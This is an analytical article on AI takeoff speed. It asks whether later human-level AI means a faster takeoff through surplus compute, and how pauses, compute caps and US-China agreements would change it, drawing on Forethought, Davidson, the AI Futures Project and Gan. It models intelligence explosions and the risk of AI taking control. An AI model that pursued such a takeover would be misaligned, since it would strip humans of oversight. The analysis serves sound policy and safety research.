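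Altman's argument about compute is strongest if AI research stalls for ten years while computers improve. It is weaker if developers spend those years training the largest models they can, because they might then already be using nearly every chip they could get, which would leave less room for a sudden expansion. If human-level AI arrived very soon, companies would not yet have spent as much on chips as they could, so the first developer to succeed could still expand quickly.

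METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) offers some support for it even in the second case. The model forecasts when AI will do 99% of the work in AI research and development. It doesn't cover takeoff, but it tracks how much compute each coder has, counting both people and AI systems as coders. In simulations where automation is nearly complete by 2030, each coder has much less compute than today, while in those where it takes until 2035, each has about as much. If a shortage of compute for experiments limits progress, the later workforce would be less constrained.

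### The case that later means slower

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which the organisation calls a rough research note, compares worlds where AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It predicts a slower takeoff in the later worlds. One reason is that if each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, people will take longer to build human-level AI, and AI will take longer to get far beyond that level.

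Suppose that ten equal improvements separate today's systems from human level, and another ten separate human level from superintelligence. Human-level AI arrives in a little over three years if each improvement takes people four months, and in ten years if each takes a year. Suppose AI then makes research eight times as fast. The second ten improvements take five months in the first case and 15 months in the second. The later takeoff would be faster only if the compute accumulated in the extra seven years sped up research by more than another factor of three.

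Forethought's other reason is that AI can speed up its own progress through several feedback loops. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish a loop that relies only on better software from others that also involve hardware. AI can improve software in days or weeks, but designing better chips takes longer, and building more chip factories takes longer still. Forethought expects AI to automate the faster loops first. If software alone is enough to reach superintelligence, the explosion could come early and be fast; otherwise, it has to wait for the slower loops.

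This second reason is weaker when the date is that of human-level AI. By 2045, AI might become able to do software research, chip design and factory planning at almost the same time. All three loops would then start together, and takeoff could be faster than with software alone.

### Davidson's estimates

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) gives numbers for the view that a later arrival means a slower takeoff. He defines takeoff as the period between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could make the necessary changes profitably, and within a year if they made it a priority. Writing contracts, for example, wouldn't count yet if a firm would need five years of reorganisation before AI could do it.

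The result depends heavily on how many operations it would take to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms. Davidson's median guess was 10^36, but he also gave the probabilities he would hold if his median were 10^31. All his probabilities assume that human-level AI arrives by 2100, and he warned that they were not robust.

| Length of takeoff | Probability with a median requirement of 10^36 | Probability with a median requirement of 10^31 |
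|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | about 25% | about 40% |
| Less than 3 years | about 50% | about 70% |
| Less than 10 years | about 80% | about 90% |

A lower requirement brings human-level AI closer and also limits the gap between the 20% and 100% points. Davidson thought that AI in 2023 could not readily automate even 1% of tasks, so the 20% point was still ahead. If the 100% point was not far away, the 20% point had to be close to it.

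A long wait can also remove one cause of a fast takeoff. In Davidson's model, takeoffs that last less than a year depend largely on developers quickly using a bigger share of the world's chips for training. They can't do this if that share is already at its maximum.

In the same model, a faster takeoff can also come with a later date. If the training requirement stays fixed, a faster takeoff means that AI becomes useful to researchers only shortly before it reaches human level, so it does less to speed up their work beforehand. Davidson found that making takeoff two years shorter delayed human-level AI by about three years. Two people using his model could therefore report opposite relationships between date and speed if one varied the difficulty of human-level AI and the other held it constant.

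Davidson's percentages describe the approach to human-level AI, while surplus compute at the first run mainly affects what happens afterwards. He thought going from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take less than a year, because so many AI systems could work on AI research. One could consistently expect a late first run to follow a long approach and still lead quickly to superintelligence.

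A review for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), considers the model useful mainly because it makes its assumptions explicit. Those assumptions, particularly about how quickly AI can replace human researchers, largely determine whether the model predicts gradual or sudden change.

### What do newer models predict?

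The AI Futures Project uses a different starting point, an "automated coder" that could replace a company's entire coding staff, and measures the time from there to superintelligence. With settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, its December 2025 model gave a 26% chance of this taking less than a year and a 43% chance of it taking less than three. Lifland himself expected a somewhat faster takeoff, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production.

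By August 2026, Eli Lifland gave a median of two years for the same interval and about a 20% chance of ten years or more, in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), also from the project, describes a change to the forecasting model that makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecast now includes the time developers need to train a new AI model before they can benefit from better algorithms.

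In the December model, earlier arrival tends to go with faster takeoff. One important factor is research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In 17% of all simulations, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of research speed take less than about 70% as long as the one before. Among simulations that reached a similar coding milestone in 2027, this was true of 35%.

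The forecasters built part of this relationship into the model by assuming that fast progress in coding usually comes with fast progress in research taste. That is plausible, since the same training methods might improve both, but it means the simulations are not independent evidence that early takeoffs are fast.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the project's forecasters, was not sure the model was right about this. He suspected takeoff after a long wait could be extremely fast, because an enormous amount of compute would have accumulated. He also thought the first methods to reach human level would probably waste compute, so AI could then find much more efficient ones.

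Subtracting one median date from another does not give the median length of takeoff. In the interview, Lifland put his median for an automated coder at about 2032 and his median for AI that beats top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks at about 2035, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. Both steps have a small chance of taking a very long time, and adding them together moved the later median back by more than 1.25 years.

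### Why is AI late?

Human-level AI could arrive late for at least four reasons that affect takeoff differently, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them alike.

| Why human-level AI is late | Effect on takeoff | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers lack an idea that compute can't replace | Faster | Chips accumulate, and the improvements that build on the idea are still undiscovered |
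| The compute requirement is high | Usually slower | The first run happens near the limit of what people can afford, and further gains probably need much more compute |
| Compute grows more slowly | Slower | Fewer chips accumulate, and fewer new ones arrive during takeoff |
| People deliberately delay it | Depends on what they stop | Chip production, research on algorithms and training can each stop or continue |

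If AI arrives late because an idea was missing, takeoff should be faster, as Shulman and Sandberg expected. This kind of delay also weakens the argument from difficulty, because one step can be much harder than the steps that follow. Researchers might need 20 years to discover how to make a system learn continually from its own work, and then improve the method tenfold in a few months.

A high compute requirement fits Forethought's argument better. If human-level AI needs a training run 1,000 times as large as expected, the next improvement will probably need a very large run too. A larger training run also leaves enough chips to run more copies of the AI, so takeoff could begin with many AI researchers but still be slow if they had to wait for compute to test their ideas.

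Slower growth in compute can by itself delay AI, for example if power stations or chip factories take longer to build than companies hoped. If AI is also waiting on a missing idea, slower growth means that less compute builds up before someone finds it. If compute doubles every five years, a ten-year wait multiplies it only fourfold.

In Forethought's description of the 2035 world, today's methods may have reached their limits and caused a brief slump in AI, or progress may have continued steadily but more slowly. A slump that ended with a new idea could lead to a faster takeoff, particularly if companies kept buying chips or could use existing ones. Steady, slow progress would probably lead to a slower takeoff. Forecasting takeoff speed for 2035 therefore requires judging which of these is more likely.

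### Learning that AI is late and making it late

Suppose a marathon runner reaches the halfway point an hour later than you expected. If you know nothing else, you should expect a slow second half, because the runner is probably slow. But if the organisers had kept the runner at the start for an hour, the late arrival would be no reason to expect a slow second half, and the runner might even be fresher.

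Forethought's argument from difficulty resembles the first case. AI's late arrival would be evidence that it is hard to improve, though the lateness would not make it harder. Altman's argument is about delays that people cause or prevent. If a company postpones a training run by a year, nobody learns that AI is harder than they thought. So even if naturally late takeoffs tend to be slow, postponing AI would not necessarily make its takeoff slow.

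A "ten-year timeline" might mean that researchers need ten years of work to reach human-level AI, or that they need only one year of work but stop for nine years first.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the project's forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A late date in those forecasts therefore reflects technical difficulty or scarce resources. Someone who expects governments to intervene should expect a later date, but that intervention isn't the reason the model's takeoffs are slower when the date is late.

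### What does a long wait teach?

As time passes without human-level AI, people should also change their minds about what is holding it back. Muehlhauser and Salamon compared waiting for AI to tossing a biased coin once a year, with human-level AI arriving the first time it lands heads. If the chance of heads is known to be 5%, the expected wait is 20 years. After ten years of tails, the expected wait is still 20 years, because the earlier tosses don't affect the next one.

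Sarma and colleagues mention an analysis of past predictions, based on limited data, which found that forecasters tended to put AGI about 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were asked. They call this a bias, and it may be one, but someone who believed AGI had a constant 5% chance of arriving each year would also predict an average wait of 20 years whenever they were asked.

A delay is more informative when forecasters don't know the annual chance of success. Suppose that compute has just become sufficient for human-level AI. If the field was hardware-limited, researchers already know roughly what to build, and the chance of success is 20% per year. If it is software-limited, the chance is only 3% per year. A forecaster starts by giving each possibility a probability of 50%. These numbers are only illustrative.

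The probability of ten years without AI is 0.8^10, or about 0.107, in the hardware-limited case. It is 0.97^10, or about 0.737, in the software-limited case. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, the probability that the field is software-limited becomes

(0.5 × 0.737) / (0.5 × 0.737 + 0.5 × 0.107) ≈ 0.87.

The table shows how the forecast changes over time. Its last column gives the chance that the first run will come at least 20 years after compute became sufficient. If affordable compute doubles every two years, after those 20 years there would be enough to run about 1,000 systems.

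| Years without AI | Probability that AI is software-limited | Expected further wait | Chance of a surplus for about 1,000 systems or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 19 years | 28% |
| 5 | 72% | 26 years | 47% |
| 10 | 87% | 30 years | 66% |

At the start, the forecaster expects human-level AI around year 19. Ten years later, the expected date has moved to around year 40, and a sudden takeoff has become much more likely. *Why early singularities are softer* points out that people have little incentive to build and maintain protections against something that seems unlikely to happen soon, so preparations could weaken while the risk of a sudden takeoff rises.

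The calculation assumes that compute was sufficient at the start. Nobody can be sure of that, and a long wait is also evidence that human-level AI needs more compute than people thought. If so, the first run would have little surplus compute.

The same observation can support either forecast. A site like Colossus 2 could perform about 3 × 10^27 operations in 100 days. If better algorithms have halved the necessary compute every eight months since the end of 2020, that is equivalent to about 1.5 × 10^30 operations with 2020 algorithms. At recent growth rates, the largest possible training run would pass Davidson's lower training requirement of 10^31 about a year from now. If that happens and no human-level AI appears, someone who uses Davidson's model should consider a higher requirement more likely, and so a slower takeoff. Someone who uses only the two coins should consider a missing idea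 more likely, and so a faster takeoff.

### How does partial progress change the forecast?

The coins provide evidence only of whether human-level AI has arrived. People also see how AI improves in the meantime, which can help them tell whether the obstacle is a missing idea or a shortage of compute.

Sandberg expected progress to be slow, intermittent and hard to predict if new ideas were the bottleneck. In 2010, he pointed out that computers had become a billion times as powerful since 1970 and that the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had not improved as radically. If ability instead rises steadily as developers use more compute, a single missing idea is a less likely explanation for a late arrival.

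Suppose a forecaster starts with three possible explanations instead of two, and steady improvement over the ten years is four times as likely under either explanation involving hardware as it is if an essential idea is missing. These numbers are again illustrative.

| Explanation | At the start | After ten years without human-level AI | If AI also improved steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute is sufficient and the software is nearly ready (20% chance per year) | 40% | 8% | 14% |
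| Compute is sufficient but an idea is missing (3% chance per year) | 40% | 55% | 23% |
| Compute is not yet sufficient (no chance so far) | 20% | 37% | 63% |

If all we know is that AI took a long time to arrive, the leading explanation is a missing idea. But if AI also improved steadily during that time, a shortage of compute becomes the leading explanation, and the forecaster should expect less surplus compute when the AI first runs.

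Partial progress can also lead forecasters to expect an earlier date. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) came three months after the December model. No automated coder had appeared, but Kokotajlo moved his median for one from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had previously estimated that the length of the coding tasks AI could complete doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now estimates 4 months and Lifland 4.5.

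The median forecast for AGI on the forecasting website Metaculus moved by much more. According to Sarma and colleagues, it was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus uses a definition of AGI that is easier to meet than many others, but if forecasters had learned only that AGI had not yet arrived, they would have moved the date later.

It is easier to tell what would count as a surprise when a forecast follows a trend. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates how many times faster AI makes coding, subtracts one to get the gain, and assumes that the gain grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. On this forecast, a year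 without an automated coder is a reason to expect a later date only if the gain has fallen behind schedule, for example by staying at 1.

Steady progress makes a large surplus of compute less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff. If AI has been improving quickly on the way to human level, it may keep doing so afterwards, according to Forethought's argument from difficulty. The clearest reason to expect a late and sudden takeoff would be several years in which AI hardly improved at skilled work even though developers kept using more compute and trying new training methods.

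## Does pausing AI development make the later takeoff faster?

A pause would probably make the later takeoff faster if companies kept adding chips throughout it and every restriction then ended at once. Takeoff would still finish later than it would have without the pause, but by less than the length of the pause. Other restrictions, such as a lasting limit on research compute, would make takeoff longer.

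The objection to pausing is that chips keep improving and accumulating while training stops. Suppose a company can train a model on 100,000 chips this year, and the number it can afford doubles every year. Without a pause, it moves to 200,000 chips, then 400,000, then 800,000, and people have a year to study each new model. If a government bans larger training runs for three years, the company can go straight from 100,000 chips to 800,000 when the ban ends. Three years of progress might then arrive in a few months. Altman prefers an early arrival for the same reason.

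Nobody can store compute, because an hour a chip spends idle is lost. During a pause, only the number and quality of chips increase. A company that pauses AI development for three years therefore ends the pause with no more chips than it would have had anyway, but its AI is three years behind its hardware.

### What different restrictions do to the supply of compute

People use "pause" for several policies that would leave developers in different positions afterwards.

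| Restriction | Chips | Algorithms | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | Keep accumulating | Keep improving | Developers can use more chips and better algorithms at once |
| Halt to all AI research | Keep accumulating if companies still serve customers | Mostly stand still | Developers have more chips, and easy discoveries may still be waiting |
| Limit on chips | Stop accumulating | Keep improving | There is little surplus, because developers have used each improvement as it came |
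| Shift of chips from research to customers | Keep accumulating | Improve more slowly | Companies can move the chips back to research |

A ban on large training runs is the kind of pause most likely to cause a jump. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* estimates that final training runs account for only about 10% of the compute that companies use for research and development. Most research could therefore continue during the ban.

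A government could halt research as well by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests. People could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, but nobody could train a more capable one.

Limiting chips prevents most of the surplus, but it also restricts uses of AI that few people worry about, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. Moving chips from research to customers avoids this restriction. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) describes pacing as capping research compute while companies continue to deploy AI. The chips would stay in use, but they would still add to the surplus if companies could return them to research as soon as the cap ended.

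### Have other technologies caught up after a pause?

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger looked for cases in which an outside event, such as a war or a new law, stopped a technology's progress while one of its main inputs kept improving, and the technology then quickly caught up with its old trend. He searched a database of 135 entries and a collection of 21 case studies, looked at several hundred graphs in total, and concluded in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* that there are no good examples.

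The nearest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not really resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years, without quite catching up to the old trend, before progress stopped again. Record attempts had small budgets, and somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner if fast cars had mattered more.

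Fibre-optic cables fit the expected pattern better, with steady growth, a pause and a rapid return to the trend. But growth paused because the next generation of cables needed three new features at the same time. This is more like a first run delayed by a missing idea than one delayed by a government.

Heninger also considered the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industrial methods improved during those years, so alcohol might have become much cheaper when the ban ended. He could not find comparable prices, but people drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that the price fell suddenly.

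He suggested three reasons why such jumps are rare:

- Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, American scientists temporarily stopped all experiments that combined DNA from different sources. Strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later, and the rules are still tighter than they were before it.
- Investors and skilled workers leave. Money might return quickly after a ban, but people who have changed careers are harder to win back.
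- Demand for the input falls. AI companies buy a large share of the most powerful chips, so chipmakers would have less reason to improve them during a pause.

The last reason is weaker if the pause applies only to training, since companies would still need chips to serve their customers. Compute might get cheaper anyway, because manufacturers also improve their factories to make chips for phones and other computers. The argument about investors is weaker for an industry with paying customers than for one that depends on promises of future success.

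The historical record is also limited evidence about AI because none of these technologies could do research on itself, whereas an AI system with more chips might help design its successor. Heninger thought a jump after a pause was plausible, but that AI would more likely resume progress at its old pace or more slowly. AI Impacts also notes that impressive new systems attract researchers to the field, so developers who pause lose some of that help and are unlikely to catch up fully. But even if AI never returned to its old trend, takeoff could still be faster than it would have been without a pause.

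### How much faster could takeoff be?

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers a simple model in which one can calculate the effect. It covers the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over this period at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*) × (*xK*)^*ε*.

*K* is the developer's total compute, and *x* is the share it uses to make AI more capable. Research productivity, *φ*(*F*), rises tenfold over the period because better AI helps more with research. Gan sets the power *ε* at one half, so four times as much research compute makes progress twice as fast. Compute doubles every six months, and so quadruples every year, whether or not anyone is pausing. After a one-year pause, research can therefore resume at twice its previous speed.

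Takeoff does not become twice as short, because compute would also have grown during a takeoff without a pause. Suppose that takeoff would normally last 18 months, as Gan assumes. If a pause of *d* months comes first, the length of takeoff, *T*, satisfies

2^(*d*/12) × (2^(*T*/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1 ≈ 1.83.

After a 12-month pause, 2^(*T*/12) is 1 + 1.83/2, or about 1.91, so takeoff lasts about 11.2 months.

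| Length of pause | Length of takeoff afterwards | Delay to the end of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 1 year | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 5 years | 1 month | 43 months |

A one-year pause postpones the end of takeoff by only about five months, because it also makes takeoff almost seven months shorter.

Compute may grow more slowly than Gan assumes. The world's AI compute recently grew about 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, an 18-month takeoff would shrink to about 12.6 months after a one-year pause and 8.5 months after a two-year pause. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that each tenfold increase in the size of computing projects will add about a year to the time they take, which would slow growth further. Investors might also buy fewer chips during a pause, as Heninger expected.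 Gan acknowledges that the model leaves out this kind of response.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) describes a larger effect. Plan A is the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement between the United States and China. In Forethought's account, software progress would pause from about 2030 while the world's compute grew about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion could take less than a day.

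These numbers depend heavily on how much extra compute speeds up research. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan estimates, 100 times as much compute makes research ten times as fast instead of 25 times. A year's progress would then take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. Parrack's estimate is similar, with 3.5 times as much compute making research about 1.9 times as fast. All of these are assumptions about research done mostly by AI, and nobody yet knows how severely a shortage of experiments would limit that research, if at all.

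### How long could an agreement last?

Growing compute also makes a pause harder to maintain, because each country has less and less time to react if the other secretly resumes. Gan considers a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up rather than six, because about 81% of its initial progress comes from learning what the leader has discovered, and there is less to learn as the gap closes.

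If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same. But the later the follower broke the agreement, the more compute it would have and the faster it would catch the halted leader. It would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement immediately, 8.6 months if it waited one year and 5.74 months if it waited two.

Gan then asks when both countries would still choose to keep the agreement. In the example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and a secret advance that the other side fails to answer is worth 3.2. If the other side finds out in time, it resumes too, and the result is an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery in time reaches

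(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%.

With less time to react, the countries need more monitoring to reach 32%, but neither will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, they can afford enough only while the follower needs at least 6.89 months to catch up. After month 18.9 of the pause, the follower needs less time than that, so they can no longer afford enough monitoring.

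| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research and can verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart its own research | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The agreement never starts |

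Safety research helps the agreement last because it makes cooperation less risky and therefore more valuable. The agreement ends sooner if the countries are closer in compute or ability, since a cheater needs less time to gain an advantage.

The figure of 18.9 months is an illustration, not a forecast. Gan took the 18-month takeoff, the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The growth of compute and the square root are Gan's assumptions, and Gan chose the values of cooperation, racing and monitoring without data on what governments want. Doubling the length of takeoff to 36 months moves the date only to month 19.1. The more general conclusion, that the time to react shrinks as long as compute grows, depends much less on the chosen numbers.

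### The proposals of late 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

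The effect on AI's abilities is probably much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's median model estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic stopped one stage of training while its other research continued. By comparison, if every developer halted all capabilities research for six weeks at the start of Gan's takeoff, the takeoff would end about two weeks later. The delay could still be useful, since its purpose was to improve security and alignment.

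Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much more capable model to help build the next one. If the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, Lifland estimates it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it lasted throughout takeoff.

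Unlike a pause, a waiting period slows each round of improvement, so the delays add up. In Lifland's estimates, it delays the later milestone more than the earlier one, which suggests that the time between them gets longer. A pause that ends before takeoff would shorten that time if chips kept accumulating during the pause.

A limit on research compute could gain more time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking control, and would use the year to arrange a more lasting agreement.

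The AI Futures Project warns that an international pause could lead to a very fast takeoff when it ends, because more unused compute could accumulate the longer it lasts. Such an agreement might delay AI development by years or even decades. A country that pauses alone has less time if its rivals continue. The project estimates that China would catch up about a year after the United States stopped.

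Forethought instead suggests that people stop building chips and chip factories, then let software improve slowly. This would keep the surplus small. The main drawback is that developers might need riskier designs to make progress on a fixed number of chips. For example, without enough chips to run very large models that reason in readable text, they might have to rely on smaller models whose reasoning people can't read.

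Forethought is unsure which approach is safer, but leans towards limiting chips first because that is easier to reverse. Governments could later allow companies to build more compute, whereas to reduce it they would have to persuade people to destroy very valuable data centres and factories.

### Is the time gained worth the time lost?

A pause delays takeoff but leaves people less time during it. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that time is most valuable in a "critical window", when AI is close to being dangerous but people can still prepare, partly because AI is by then capable enough to help them. A six-month pause well before that window delays it without lengthening it. If surplus compute then speeds up progress, the window could become shorter.

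By Gan's numbers, a one-year pause shortens an 18-month takeoff by 6.8 months. The pause is worthwhile if a month of it is worth more than about 56% of a month of takeoff. For a five-year pause, the threshold is only about 28%, because no pause can shorten the takeoff by more than 18 months. But treating every month of takeoff as equally valuable probably overstates the value of long pauses. Governments might manage with 11 months instead of 18, but they would have almost no chance to respond if takeoff lasts only one month.

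When the pause happens also matters. In these calculations, it begins once AI can automate coding, so researchers can study a very capable system during it. If the pause came several years earlier, they would have only weaker systems, and chips would have longer to accumulate before takeoff began.

A faster takeoff isn't necessarily more dangerous in every respect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, separates the monthly danger of operating a powerful system from the danger of each step to a stronger one. After a pause, developers pass through the most dangerous levels more quickly, so they spend less time exposed to those systems. An early one-year pause therefore reduces the risk of catastrophe by about five percentage points even if nobody learns anything about safety. This assumes that a step is no more dangerous when developers take it quickly.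 People who worry about surplus compute usually believe the opposite, because a rushed step leaves less time to notice mistakes.

In this model, a pause helps much more if people learn about safety during it. Gan assumes a 75% risk of losing control of AI if development continues at full speed. That figure comes from the AI Futures Project and is far above the 5% to 10% medians in surveys of AI researchers. A one-year pause near the start, with research compute moved to safety, lowers the modelled risk to about 20%, even if developers then resume with their usual share of compute. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan estimated it by fitting the model to another of the AI Futures Project's judgements.

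The best time to start a pause is also uncertain. Gan finds that the pause should come at the start of takeoff if early safety lessons remain useful. But if safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff and half of the early lessons become outdated, a one-year pause does the most good when it begins in month nine.

Restrictions that last throughout takeoff avoid the trade-off, but they add time at different points. The table below applies Gan's equations to several policies. The last column shows how long AI takes to make the second half of its gain in capability, when Gan assumes most of the danger occurs.

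| Policy | Whole takeoff, after any pause | Second half of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 18 months | 2.9 months |
| One-year pause, then full speed | 11.2 months | 2.1 months |
| Two-year pause, then full speed | 6.5 months | 1.4 months |
| Research on capabilities limited to 7.7% of compute instead of 50% | 30 months | 3.8 months |
| No new chips during takeoff | 32 months | 7.6 months |

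The limit on research compute adds a year to takeoff, but about 11 of the 12 months come in the first half. The AI Futures Project criticizes fixed limits for this too, and would prefer rules that slow progress more as AI becomes more dangerous. A freeze on chips slows the second half more because developers can't offset it with new hardware. But it would be very expensive, and every country with advanced chip factories would have to take part.

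Lifting the restrictions gradually could also keep a pause from shortening takeoff. After a one-year pause in Gan's model, a developer has four times as much compute as before. It could follow its original 18-month path exactly by using one-eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research and customers. Takeoff would then end a year later than without the pause. But for the whole 18 months, somebody would have to stop developers from using the other chips to go faster.
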